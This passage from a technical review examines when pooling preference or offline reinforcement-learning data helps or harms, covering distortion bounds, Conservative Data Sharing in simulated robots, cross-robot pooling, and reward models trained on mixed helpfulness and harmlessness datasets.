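| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would. Most of this drop in accuracy for the minority had already happened at 2:1. The model's average accuracy over all users is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who tracked only that average would miss the problem. The simulated users were deliberately given different tastes, and the tastes of real groups may overlap much more.

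### How much average satisfaction pooling can lose

A developer might accept some loss for a minority if people were satisfied on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether comparisons can guarantee even that. They define a method's distortion as the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method's policy always achieves at least half the best possible average value.

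Each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry formula, in which the difference between two values is multiplied by k, a measure of how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

even with infinitely many people. Standard reward training, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a distortion of at most the square of this. The exact figure is unknown, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is above the minimum and grows at least about as fast as k.

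| Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | k | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Gölz and colleagues use the 99% case as an illustration and call 2.34 a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee. In the 99% case, the best method guarantees 43% of the achievable value, and standard training guarantees at least 18%.

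The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistent choices reveal how much people care. If someone picks A only 60% of the time, the difference must be small to them, but someone who always picks A might care a little or a great deal.

The proof of the lower limit uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. With k at 4.60, suppose 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The strong preferences of the 2.3% exactly offset the weak preferences of everyone else, so each answer wins half its comparisons. The special answer has an average value of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but no method can identify it, and a guess among many answers will almost always be wrong.

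In this population, the best answer is 2.34 times as good as the rest, but the difference is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A large distortion therefore doesn't always mean a large loss. The proof also depends on each person making only one comparison. If people make several, the limit applies only to methods that rarely choose an answer that loses a majority vote against each of the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a more elaborate method could do better than the limit by using the connections between one person's choices.

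Standard training has much weaker guarantees when a limit on drift keeps the policy close to the starting model, because the distortion can then grow exponentially with k. Suppose, again with k at 4.60, that almost all comparisons are against an answer C that the starting model hardly ever writes. In the population, 96% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.6%, so B gets a higher score than A. The limit stops the policy from writing C often, so training makes it write B, the higher-scoring of the other two. But A is worth about five times as much as B on average and would win about 70% of direct comparisons between them.

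This matters for pooled feedback because preference datasets often contain answers from models other than the one in training. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the exponential loss can still occur when the answers come from the starting model. They prove that the distortion has no upper limit if the developer also pairs answers in a correlated way, such as matching strong answers with strong ones.

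Nash learning from human feedback avoids these extreme losses. It trains a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy within the same drift limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that it reaches the lowest possible distortion, 2.34 in the 99% case, regardless of the drift limit or how the developer picks the pairs.

Its guarantee covers the average, not each group. In the 60–40 example without a drift limit, it would always answer A, the last choice of 40 people, whereas Borda picks the compromise. Holliday and colleagues also prove that, when the penalty for drifting is too weak, extra support for an answer can make its policy less likely to give that answer. DPO does not have this defect.

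### What more labels can fix

Collecting more labels in the same proportions reduces noise but not the error from averaging two groups that disagree. In the 60–40 example, the standard error of the measured share that prefers A to B falls from about 0.05 with 100 labels to 0.005 with 10,000. But the share converges on 0.6, which describes neither group and is off by 0.6 for the minority.

Pooling can still help this minority on pairs where the groups agree. Both groups prefer B to C, so the majority's labels on that pair are as useful to the minority as its own. Whether pooling helps a group overall therefore depends on how many of the relevant pairs the groups disagree on, and on whether the group has enough labels of its own without pooling.

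Collecting more comparisons can't reveal average value either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better than A on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse than A on average. People in both cases split 50–50 between A and B, so a method that uses only their choices can't distinguish the two populations.

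Unlike comparisons, other kinds of feedback can record how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict numerical ratings learns the average value of each answer, provided the ratings measure value accurately. People use rating scales differently, so the result would be approximate. Even so, the common practice of turning ratings into pairs discards the information about intensity.

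Asking each person more than one question also helps. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out which types of people exist and how common each is. Those proofs assume that preferences depend linearly on an answer's features. By contrast, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that no finite set of pairwise choices can identify hidden types and that developers need rankings of three or more answers. The two results rest on different assumptions, so the number of questions a developer would need in practice is uncertain.

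Even complete knowledge of what people want doesn't remove the conflict if everyone must get the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of user. One type values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, and the other type values them the opposite way. Any policy that doesn't distinguish between the types has an average value of 0.5, while a policy that is given each user's type can reach 1. They also prove that information about users that is unrelated to their preferences doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

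## Experiments with simulated robots that share recorded data

Pooling data can do harm even when every label is correct. The clearest evidence comes from simulated robots. Researchers calculate the reward in a simulator with a formula, and they can apply any task's formula to any recorded movement, so there are no conflicting labels from annotators who disagree.

These experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without new trials. Each step in the record includes the robot's situation, its action, the situation that followed and the reward. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the record is called the behaviour policy. In the multi-task version, each task has its own part of the record, and the developer has to decide whether to also use the other tasks' data when training for a given task.

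In offline learning, a value function may wrongly give a high value to an action that appears nowhere in the recorded data, and the learner cannot try the action to discover the error. Most methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, a conservatism that *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the field's dominant design principle. According to *CDCP* (2026), errors about unseen actions are more pronounced with several tasks because there are more values to estimate.

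### Relabelling

Suppose the record contains a step in which a two-legged robot runs forward at a speed of 2, with its body 0.05 above its starting height. The reward for running forward is the speed, so the step earns 2. Under the reward for running backward it earns −2. The reward for jumping is ten times the gain in height minus the speed, which comes to −1.5. (All three rewards also subtract a tiny penalty for forceful actions.)

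Relabelling replaces the recorded reward with the one the target task's formula gives. The robot and its physics are the same in all three tasks, so a recorded step shows an action's effect as accurately for jumping as for running. Relabelled data therefore has correct rewards, and if sharing it makes a policy worse, the cause must be something other than incorrect rewards.

### The walker experiment

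In *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested this with a simulated walker and the three tasks above. They built three mixtures of data. "Medium" data came from a single half-trained policy, "expert" data from a fully trained one, and "replay" data from many policies from early in training. For each task, they trained one policy on that task's data alone and another on all the data with relabelled rewards.

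The experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recorded data and raises that of recorded ones. The network received the task's identity as an input, so it could in principle learn a separate behaviour for each task.

The last two columns below show the divergence between the policy learned from the task's own data and the behaviour policy of each dataset. Divergence is zero if the two policies choose every action with the same probability.

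| Data and task | Own steps | Return, own data | Return, all data | Divergence, own data | Divergence, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, forward | 109,900 | 998.9 | 966.2 | 3.70 | 10.39 |
| Replay, backward | 109,980 | 1,298.6 | 1,147.5 | 4.55 | 12.70 |
| Replay, jump | 109,511 | 1,603.1 | 1,224.7 | 3.57 | 15.89 |
| Medium, forward | 27,646 | 297.4 | 848.7 | 6.53 | 11.78 |
| Medium, backward | 31,298 | 207.5 | 600.4 | 4.44 | 10.13 |
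| Medium, jump | 100,000 | 351.1 | 776.1 | 5.57 | 21.27 |
| Replay, forward | 109,900 | 590.1 | 701.4 | 1.49 | 7.76 |
| Medium, backward | 31,298 | 614.7 | 756.7 | 1.91 | 12.2 |
| Expert, jump | 5,000 | 1,575.2 | 885.1 | 3.12 | 27.5 |

Each group of three rows is one mixture. Sharing everything improved five of the nine results. In the all-medium mixture, the paper reports that it raised the average return from 285.3 to 747.7, although the three returns in the table average 741.7. But in the last mixture, it cut the return for jumping from 1,575.2 to 885.1. The training data still included all 5,000 expert jumping steps, along with about 28 times as many running steps, all labeled with the correct reward for jumping.

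### The explanation from the behaviour policy

Yu and colleagues argue that added data does harm by changing the behaviour policy that the learner has to stay near. Suppose the data contains 5 steps in which an expert jumper bends its knees in a certain situation. Sharing adds 95 steps in which a runner in the same situation strides forward. Under the behaviour policy of the pooled data, the robot now bends its knees in that situation only 5% of the time. The reward still favours bending, but the method penalises the learner for bending much more often than that.

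They support this with a lower bound on how well the learned policy performs:

J(learned) ≥ J(behaviour) − C/(1 − γ)² × average of √(D(s)/n(s)) + α/(1 − γ) × D

J is a policy's expected total reward. D(s) is the divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy in situation s, D is the average of D(s), and n(s) is the number of times s appears in the record. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count, α sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the data, and C is a constant.

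J(behaviour) is the return that the recorded behaviour would earn on the target task. It is the starting point for any improvement, and poor data lowers it.

The middle term, the sampling error, is large when the learned policy often visits situations that the recorded data barely covers, or acts there very differently from the data. Errors build up over long tasks, so the term contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

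The last term strengthens the guarantee to account for improvement. The learner moves away from the behaviour policy only if the estimated gain exceeds the penalty, so a larger departure implies a larger estimated gain. Divergence therefore appears in the bound with both positive and negative signs, and increasing it doesn't necessarily weaken the guarantee.

For the expert jumping data, sharing raised the measured divergence about 8.8-fold. To keep the sampling error from growing, n(s) would have to rise by the same factor in the situations a jumper visits. The whole dataset grew 29-fold, but the running data probably contains few steps high in the air.

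### How well the explanation fits

Divergence rose in all nine rows of the table, including the five where sharing helped. Some rise is almost inevitable when data from other tasks is added, because training had already pulled each policy towards its own task's data. The second-largest rise was for medium jumping, where the return more than doubled.

The bound is consistent with that result but couldn't have predicted it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra data reduced sampling error or was of better quality. For medium jumping, the divergence rose 3.8-fold while the dataset grew only 1.6-fold, so sampling error could have fallen only if the new steps covered situations that were rare in the old data. The paper doesn't report how often each situation appears in the data.

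The return without sharing better predicts whether sharing helps in this table. The five results that improved with sharing started between 207.5 and 614.7, and the four that got worse started between 998.9 and 1,603.1. The same pattern holds within each of the three tasks. It fits the first term of the bound, since other tasks' data is more likely to lower the quality of good data than of poor data.

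Yu and colleagues' tests with a simulated robot arm that worked from camera images show a similar pattern. Sharing all the data raised the success rate on all seven lifting tasks, where rates without sharing ranged from 20.0% to 69.4%. It lowered the rate by 6 to 10 percentage points on all three placing tasks, where rates without sharing were between 80.3% and 86.1%. The margins of error overlap, and placing differs from lifting in other ways too. Closing a drawer, in another set of tasks, was an exception, since it succeeded 99% of the time without sharing and sharing did not lower that rate.

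### Conservative Data Sharing

Yu and colleagues' remedy, Conservative Data Sharing (CDS), selects individual steps. For each target task, it works as follows:

1. Relabel every step from the other tasks with the target task's reward.
2. Estimate the value of each relabelled step cautiously, by taking the usual estimate and subtracting a penalty if the current policy takes the action more often than the data does.
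3. Make the same estimate for the target task's own steps, and find a chosen quantile of those values, such as the median.
4. Share a relabelled step only if its value is at or above that quantile.
5. Improve the policy on the enlarged dataset, then repeat the selection with the new value estimates.

In practice, they replaced the yes-or-no decision in step 4 with a weight between 0 and 1. If the cutoff is 40 and the scale of the weighting is 10, a step worth 55 gets a weight of 0.82 and a step worth 25 gets 0.18. For the state-based tasks, half of each training batch also came from the target task's own data, however small that was. (Routing prompts among reward models is a related idea, but there the developer selects a model instead of data.)

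The table compares CDS with the two extremes. In the mazes, a four-legged robot has to reach different goals. Yu and colleagues assigned the recorded runs to goals either at random or according to where each run ended.

| Setting | Own data | All data | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, average return | 926.6 | 781.0 | 1,013.6 |
| Doors and drawers, success | 33.4% | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Large maze, random assignment | 13.3% | 16.7% | 22.8% |
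| Large maze, by end point | 19.2% | 20.6% | 24.6% |
| Medium maze, random assignment | 21.6% | 22.9% | 36.7% |
| Medium maze, by end point | 17.0% | 12.4% | 18.5% |
| Lifting and placing from images | 60.8% | 66.4% | 74.8% |

CDS had the highest average in every row, and its weights look sensible. When the target task was opening a door, steps from closing the door received an average weight of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for opening a drawer and 0.02 for closing a drawer.

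The averages hide some losses, so the next table breaks down the walker results, with divergence in brackets. It includes a basic version of CDS, which is meant to share a step only if that doesn't increase divergence.

| Task | Own data | All data | Basic CDS | Full CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 590.1 (1.49) | 701.4 (7.76) | 968.6 (14.31) | 1,057.9 (1.49) |
| Backward | 614.7 (1.91) | 756.7 (12.2) | 594.5 (8.26) | 564.8 (6.09) |
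| Jump | 1,575.2 (3.12) | 885.1 (27.5) | 1,501.8 (13.25) | 1,418.2 (2.91) |

Full CDS scored higher than using only a task's own data on just one task, running forward. On the other two, it scored somewhat lower, though within the margin of error. It avoided most of the damage to jumping but did not guarantee a result as good as using only the jumping data.

The jumping results support the explanation based on divergence from the behaviour policy, because full sharing had by far the highest divergence and the lowest return. The running results don't support it, because full sharing had both the highest divergence and the best return on running backward. On running forward, basic CDS had the highest divergence but still did much better than full sharing. In the mazes, basic CDS failed completely in three of the four settings. Low divergence alone is therefore a poor target, and a method also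 has to account for how useful the new data is.

CDS needs a reward formula that applies to any step and assumes that all tasks have the same physics. *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (2026) considers the more general problem of supplementing a small target dataset with data from tasks that may differ in physics as well as reward.

### Sharing data with a reward of zero

In a follow-up, *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a reward formula. They gave every shared step the lowest possible reward, usually zero, even if its true reward was higher.

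Their theory explains why this often doesn't ruin the policy. The new bound has an extra term for reward bias, which depends on how much reward the false labels remove from each step and on whether the learned policy takes that step more or less often than it appears in the data. If 1% of the steps have true rewards and the rest differ only in having false zeros, the average reward of every action shrinks to 1% of its true value. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so the learner can still find the best one. The bias does harm when false zeros fall mainly on good actions that are missing from the labelled data.

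Yu and colleagues tested data sharing on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million shared ones. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Own data | Shared data | Own data only | All, correct rewards | All, zero rewards | CDS, correct rewards | CDS, zero rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 86.1 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
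| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 112.3 | 108.4 | 106.6 | 106.1 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 38.9 | 9.9 | 41.2 | 33.2 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 107.5 | 106.7 | 111.1 | 108.9 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 69.8 | 47.1 | 92.3 | 63.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 102.8 | 95.9 | 110.9 | 101.2 |

In the second row, adding medium data to expert data lowered the score by about 12 points, whether or not the added rewards were correct. The quality of the recorded behaviour was enough to cause this drop, since there was only one task and therefore no conflict between goals.

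The first row is harder to explain, because random data helped even though it is worse than medium data. One possible reason is that a robot acting at random soon falls over. It would then rarely reach the situations an expert reaches, so its data would do little to change the behaviour policy in those situations.

Wrong rewards did matter in the fourth row, where sharing data helped when the rewards were correct and hurt when they were set to zero. They also mattered in the door-closing task. The door starts closed in the other tasks' data, so 99.2% of the shared data deserved a reward. The success rate was 48.3% with correct rewards and 12.3% with zeros, although both figures varied widely between runs.

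A more obvious approach is to train a model on the labelled steps to predict the missing rewards, but this did worse than labelling them all zero in most of the tests. With 10,000 expert steps and a million medium ones, predicted rewards scored 51.7 and zeros 64.4 in the same set of runs. In a maze, the scores were 0.0 and 82.7. According to Yu and colleagues, a predictor sometimes overestimates a reward and the policy then learns to exploit those errors, while a label of zero is never an overestimate. More labels nearly closed the gap on the hopper, where predicted rewards scored 96.7 and zeros 99.2 with 20,000 expert steps. Other researchers have continued to work on prediction, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a more flexible regression for it.

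### Larger value networks

Besides selecting data, another response to interference is to use a larger or better-designed network. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) is the main offline test of this approach. The researchers trained one value network on recorded play from 40 Atari games, with a shared body and a separate output for each game. The recorded play averaged 51% of human level, and the trained network reached 77.8%.

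Replacing the usual squared-error penalty with classification, in which the network assigns probabilities to a set of value ranges, raised the median score of the larger of two networks from 59.5% to 98.9%. With squared error, if one game has values near 10 and another has values near 1,000, a 10% error gives a penalty of 1 in the first game and 10,000 in the second, so the second dominates training. But the squared-error version already included a correction for differences in reward scale, so those differences may not fully explain the improvement. *Stop Regressing* (2024) also found that classification works much better than squared error on 40 offline games as networks grow.

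These results show that pooled networks can become much better, but they don't show that pooling beats training a separate network for each task. The 2022 paper compares its network mainly with other pooled methods, not with 40 separate offline networks. In its tests on new games with little data, a network already trained on the 40 games did 45% better than one trained from scratch.

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) did compare pooled networks with specialists, but mostly in online training, where the robot keeps making new trials. The pooled networks matched or beat the specialists. Gradient conflicts became rarer as the networks grew, as in the language-model experiments by Huang and colleagues. When each task had its own output, pooling beat separate training only above a certain network size. Giving the network a learned description of the task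 as an input worked better at every size.

Size didn't remove the difficulty of learning from fixed data. On 80 tasks, the online version of Nauman and colleagues' method did nearly 20% better than the offline version, as one would expect if part of the problem lies in the recorded data itself. But the offline version also had an extra training term that made it imitate the data, so access to new trials wasn't the only difference between them.

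Whether pooling looks harmful can also depend on which tasks the researchers test. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding training tasks to a model of fixed size lowered its scores on those tasks but raised them on new ones. The paper attributes the drop to the model's limited capacity.

### Pooling data from different robots

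*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) pooled walking data from 16 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. This differs from relabelling because the same action has different effects on different bodies.

With expert data, pooling had almost no effect on the average score (63.35, against 63.30 for separate training). When 70% of the data came from the early, clumsy part of training, pooling lowered the average slightly, from 39.42 to 37.57, but some robots' scores changed far more. The four-legged Go2 rose from 13.76 to 52.39, while two humanoids, the H1 and the G1, fell from 54.47 to 6.00 and from 78.93 to 0.86. As with the walker, the robots that gained the most had scored badly when trained separately and those that lost the most had scored well, although several other robots with good scores hardly changed.

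Abe and colleagues blame gradient conflict, which became more frequent as they added clumsy data and more varied robots. They also report a correlation of 0.815 between how much a robot gained from pooling and how well its gradients agreed with the others'. But they calculated this from only the six robots whose scores changed by more than 10 points. Across all 16 robots, the figures in their table give a correlation of about 0.28.

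The researchers' remedy provides better evidence. They grouped robots with similar bodies and updated the policy for one group at a time, which raised the average from 37.57 to 51.98. Nearly half of that gain came from making more updates, since the ordinary method reached 44.20 with the same number. The remaining 7.78 points can't come from a better behaviour policy, because the data was the same. Random groups helped very little, and grouping mainly by the number of legs made results worse.

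Gradient conflict and the pull of poor data can therefore both contribute to the harm from pooling, and clumsy data seems to worsen both. Both problems remain. *DaCe-DT* (2026) describes gradient interference as a continuing challenge for offline multi-task learning, and *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual pull towards the dataset makes learners struggle wherever the recorded steps are poor. But a theoretical paper, *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025), finds that a shared representation can greatly reduce the amount of data needed, particularly when each task has few samples.

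### What applies to language models

One condition for CDS is that actions have the same effects in every task. Ordinary text generation meets this condition better than many robots do, because the next state is always the text so far plus the new token. Yu and colleagues' 2021 paper also lists different user preferences among the cases where only the reward differs.

The other condition, that the developer can recompute the reward, holds for some automatic checks. For example, a program can test an old answer against a new length limit. But it can't work out how a different group of people would have judged an old preference pair. A reward model could predict those judgements, though the results with predicted rewards suggest this is risky when the model was trained on few labels.

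The behaviour policy probably has less influence in the usual training of language models. The penalty for drifting is measured from the starting model, which doesn't change when developers merge more preference datasets. The policy also writes new answers during training, so training can reveal that an untried kind of answer scores badly. The robot results are more relevant to the earlier stage, in which developers train the starting model to imitate example answers. If they pool a few excellent answers with many mediocre ones, the mixture shapes the model that later training has to stay near.

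Reward models have less in common with the robot experiments. They score finished answers, so an error doesn't spread from one step to the next as it can in a value function, and their training usually includes no behaviour policy to stay close to. Bradley-Terry training already treats each comparison as a classification problem, so reward models can't get the large gain that came from replacing squared error in the Atari experiments. If merging preference datasets makes a reward model worse, the more likely causes are conflicting labels, mismatched prompts and answers, or interference between gradients.

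## Experiments on reward models trained from mixed preference datasets

The first evidence that preference datasets can have conflicting effects on a reward model involved helpfulness and harmlessness, two qualities that developers want in every chatbot.

### Helpful and harmless comparisons

Anthropic collected its early preference data in two parts. In one, annotators asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the less harmful of the two counted as better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that a reward model trained on one part did much worse than chance on the other. This means the model had learned a preference that was usually wrong on the other part. For example, a model that has learned to prefer the more detailed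 answer will prefer burglary instructions to a refusal.

Training on both parts together worked much better. Larger reward models did better on both kinds of comparison at once, and their accuracy depended less on the proportion of each in the training data. One model can learn both standards because the prompt usually shows which one applies. For example, an assistant should help with a request for a recipe but refuse a request for a poison.

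*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for harmlessness data alone. A reward model trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness and adversarial comparisons agreed with people's general preferences on 41.9% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because they expected a single model to have difficulty performing well on both. The helpfulness model's accuracy was 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs and 62.8% on its safety pairs. The safety model's accuracy was 64.5% on safety and 56.2% on helpfulness. Each model was more accurate in its own area, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on safety.

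Both models were trained on mixed data. About half the helpfulness model's data came from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets, and about a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. The team saw no negative transfer from the public datasets. They did not test one model trained on all the data, so their comparison shows that the standards for helpfulness and safety differ, but not that pooling the data does harm.

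### Five datasets, separately and together

Zeng and colleagues compared reward models trained on pooled data with reward models trained on a single dataset. They used five datasets: Anthropic's helpful comparisons, its harmless comparisons, conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, answers based on web searches, and summaries. The datasets had between 17,106 and 92,858 training pairs, so the researchers drew about 40,000 from each, repeating pairs from the smaller ones. At each model size, they trained one reward model per dataset and another on all five.

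Each cell below shows two accuracies in per cent, the first for models trained only on that dataset and the second for the model trained on all five. The averages are the means of the five rows and differ slightly from some of those printed in the paper.

| Test set | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 67.81 / 65.00 | 68.06 / 66.49 | 73.08 / 72.10 | 75.29 / 73.85 |
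| Harmless | 69.07 / 64.57 | 70.84 / 66.73 | 74.84 / 72.70 | 74.82 / 73.91 |
| OpenAssistant | 62.43 / 60.13 | 60.86 / 63.37 | 63.58 / 64.62 | 65.98 / 65.36 |
| Web answers | 65.70 / 66.00 | 64.93 / 64.48 | 67.07 / 71.95 | 67.07 / 71.98 |
| Summaries | 62.56 / 57.49 | 62.33 / 58.95 | 68.65 / 69.30 | 71.18 / 69.59 |
| Average accuracy | 65.51 / 62.64 | 65.40 / 64.00 | 69.44 / 70.13 | 70.87 / 70.94 |
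| Calibration error | 0.0362 / 0.0541 | 0.0342 / 0.0456 | 0.0334 / 0.0570 | 0.0275 / 0.0561 |

Pooling lowered the smallest model's accuracy on four of the five datasets, and its average over all five fell by 2.9 points. The pooled model was trained on as many target pairs as the specialist, plus about 160,000 others, so the drop can't be due to having less target data. At 7 billion parameters, pooling raised the average by 0.7 points, and at 13 billion it made almost no difference.

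Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models have enough capacity to handle diverse preferences. The harmlessness row supports this best, since the loss from pooling shrank with each increase in model size, from 4.5 points to 0.9.

The rest of the table supports them less well. The two smaller models are Pythia models and the two larger ones are Llama 2 models, which were trained on far more text, so size isn't the only difference. Doubling the size halved the average loss within the Pythia family, but nearly doubling it within the Llama 2 family removed most of the average gain.

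That gain also came entirely from the web-answer dataset, where pooling improved both Llama 2 models by about 4.9 points. Across the other datasets, pooling lowered the average score by 0.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. The web-answer dataset was the smallest, and according to the mathematical arguments, small datasets should gain the most from pooling. But OpenAssistant was almost as small and gained little. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the web-answer test has only 901 pairs and its scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

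### Expected calibration error

Accuracy shows only whether the better answer got the higher score. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. For a reward model, confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer it scores higher is the preferred one. Zeng and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, put each test pair in a bin according to the model's confidence, and calculated:

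ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a reward model is 65% confident about 60 of 100 pairs and gets 36 of them (60%) right. It is 95% confident about the other 40 and gets 32 (80%) right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, compared with zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

Pooling increased calibration error at all four model sizes in the table. The increase was larger in the Llama 2 models than in the Pythia models, and the error doubled at 13 billion parameters. The claim that pooling harms larger models less is therefore true, at best, only for accuracy.

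It is less clear how much calibration matters. Zeng and colleagues compared two reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both were about 72% accurate on helpfulness and harmlessness, but one had half the calibration error because of a reweighting scheme called MORE. They used each reward model to pick the best of four answers to each of many prompts, then trained a separate chatbot on each model's picks. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot from the better-calibrated reward model in 45% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 32%.

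Better calibration can't be the direct cause of this result, because picking the best of four answers depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Halving every score would change the model's confidence, and so its calibration error, but not which answer came first. The two reward models must have ranked some answers differently in a way their accuracy on test pairs didn't capture. The size of the scores has a more direct effect in reinforcement learning, where training balances reward against a penalty for policy drift.

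A lower calibration error can also be a sign of worse data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a random 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, and the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The noisy labels had made the reward model less confident, so it was overconfident less often. Developers therefore need to look at calibration and accuracy together.

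### Datasets with the same aim

Datasets can teach different standards even when their makers had the same goal. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. The paper mainly studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. But it also reports results for larger models trained on each dataset's original labels, which give a cleaner test of transfer. The accuracies below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the original labels.

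| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.64 | 67.76 | 71.47 |
| HelpSteer3 | 60.98 | 79.34 | 73.50 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.67 | 71.26 | 77.31 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.54 | 92.64 | 90.24 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.88 | 89.28 | 81.19 |
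| RAIL | 70.23 | 96.48 | 91.06 |

On each helpfulness test, the model trained on the matching dataset did best, by an average of about 8 points. For example, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 11.7 points below the matching model on Anthropic Helpful. Across all six datasets and two model families, training on a mismatched dataset lowered scores by 5.22 points on average. Replacing the original labels with a small model's labels lowered them by only another 1.15 points under the ordinary method, so most of the gap was already present with the original labels. Le and colleagues' remedy, which keeps the larger model's internal representations close to their state before training, reduced this additional loss to 0.23 points.

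The harmlessness datasets transferred better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on RAIL unexpectedly beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself by 7.2 points, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. The two datasets evidently use similar standards for what counts as safe, and the distinction may be clearer in RAIL's pairs. A single-task baseline can therefore be weak because its own data is poor, which makes it easier for a pooled model to beat.

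Poor transfer also makes reward models worse at picking the best answer. Le and colleagues used reward models trained on a small model's labels to pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked correctly 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful.

These experiments test models trained without the target data, so they don't show what happens when a developer adds other data to it. A model trained only on HelpSteer3 may fail on Anthropic's prompts because its training data contained nothing like them. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) and its preferred answers 389, while Anthropic Helpful's average 162 and 56. People chose between answers to label both of those datasets, while GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues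 acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. A pooled model could learn to handle both kinds of prompt, as Anthropic's mixed models did.

### Large pools against the best single source

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of pooled and separate data. They trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined, then averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The pooled model averaged 68.9, which was higher than 36 of the 39 single-dataset models and equal to one. The other two scored higher, with the best at 69.4.

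This is strong evidence that pooling usually beats picking a dataset at random. Liu and colleagues take it as proof that piling up preference pairs doesn't work, because one dataset did better than all the datasets combined. But the difference was only half a point, and in another of their experiments, reward models trained on three comparable samples of data differed by up to 0.6 points. The best dataset is also a mixture, made for the OLMo 2 language model, so the result is evidence for selective mixing over indiscriminate mixing, not for using a single source instead of a pool.

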